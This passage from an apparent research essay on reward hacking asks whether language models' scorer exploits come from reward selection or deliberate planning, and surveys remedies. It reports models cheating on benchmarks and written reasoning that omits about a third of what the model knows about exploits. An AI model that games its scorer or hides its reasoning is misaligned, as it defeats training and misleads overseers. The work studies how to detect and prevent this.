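The public evidence does not show whether the model foresaw any of this. Researchers could find out by running the search again, with and without giving the model access to the scoring code, and counting how often the exploit appears among new variants before selection acts on them. If access makes no difference, the exploit more likely arose by accident. Sakana AI also reported that the system found other exploits in the benchmark, and some of these may have arisen differently.

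### Selection that builds a planner

The evidence so far fits a combination of selection and planning better than either alone. In this account, training first rewards exploits that the model finds by accident or learned from earlier data. These rewards strengthen the model's ability to predict the scorer. The model then uses that ability to propose further exploits, and reward determines which of them persist. In the experiment by Beigi and colleagues, the model used exploits before it recognised them as wrong, later learned to explain them, and cheated less when the researchers removed the related internal activity.

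An account that combines selection and planning is useful only if it makes predictions that could fail. Otherwise it can explain almost any result, because we can attribute an exploit that appears suddenly to planning and one that spreads slowly to selection.

One way to test it is to train some models with an exploitable scorer and others with a sound one, then give all of them a new, faulty scorer. Half of the models in each group would also receive an accurate description of it. The researchers would count exploits before giving any reward:

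- If selection only amplifies particular exploits, neither the earlier training nor the description should help a model find a new one.
- If models plan well without any practice at cheating, the description should help both groups about equally.
- If selection builds the planner, the description should help the models with the exploitable scorer much more.

It would count against the combined account if the two groups benefited equally, because that would suggest that the ability to plan exploits comes from general training and owes little to rewards for cheating. It would also count against the account if removing the model's representation of the scorer left the number of new exploits unchanged, since the exploits would then have some other source. And if planned exploits kept spreading for a long time under a scorer that no longer rewarded them, then reward could not be retaining them.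 The rapid fall in cheating under the sound scorer is evidence against this last possibility, at least in one model.

### Remedies

If exploits arise by accident and spread through reward, the remedy is to stop rewarding them before they become common. Designers can patch the scorer, remove cheating examples from the training data and penalise drift from the original model. They can also restart from a checkpoint that predates the exploit, because a patch alone leaves other exploits more common than they were at the start.

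Changing the order of the training problems can delay cheating. Deng and colleagues used a simulator to choose four orderings that seemed likely to do this, then tested them in real training. On average, cheating began 97% later than with four standard orderings, and the models solved slightly more problems honestly before it began. Starting with easy problems, which is common practice, led to earlier cheating than many of the alternatives. The delay helps only if training can stop before the exploit becomes dominant.

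Varying the scorer makes it harder for any single exploit to spread. If models plan, though, this may not be enough, and it could even do harm, because varied but faulty scorers can select for a general ability to exploit scorers. Variation is safer when exploits that work on one scorer fail on the others, so that only the intended solution earns reward consistently.

The model's aims therefore matter more under the planning account, because in the experiment with the sound scorer, cheating nearly disappeared but the model could still explain exploits. Designers probably can't remove that ability without harming useful ones, because a good programmer also has to understand what a test fails to check. They would have to train the model not to use an exploit, or to report it, even when it expects the exploit to score highly.

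Inoculation prompting is one attempt to protect a model's aims while its scorer is still faulty. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* reports that Anthropic has used it on at least two of its models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and cites evidence that it only partly protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a related method, which labels the kind of evaluation the model faces in the hope that the model learns how its behaviour should change under a stronger evaluation than the one available in training. Its two experiments were deliberately small and offer only initial evidence.

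If selection builds the planner, it also matters how early designers detect it. Beigi and colleagues found that answers to their questions about exploits could predict cheating before it became common. When a checkpoint cheated in less than 5% of attempts but explained exploits well, the model was cheating in 37% of attempts 20 steps later. The model's written reasoning gave less warning because it left out about a third of the understanding of exploits that the questions revealed. Designers who ask such questions during training could fix the scorer and go back to an earlier checkpoint while the model still has little practice at exploiting the scorer.
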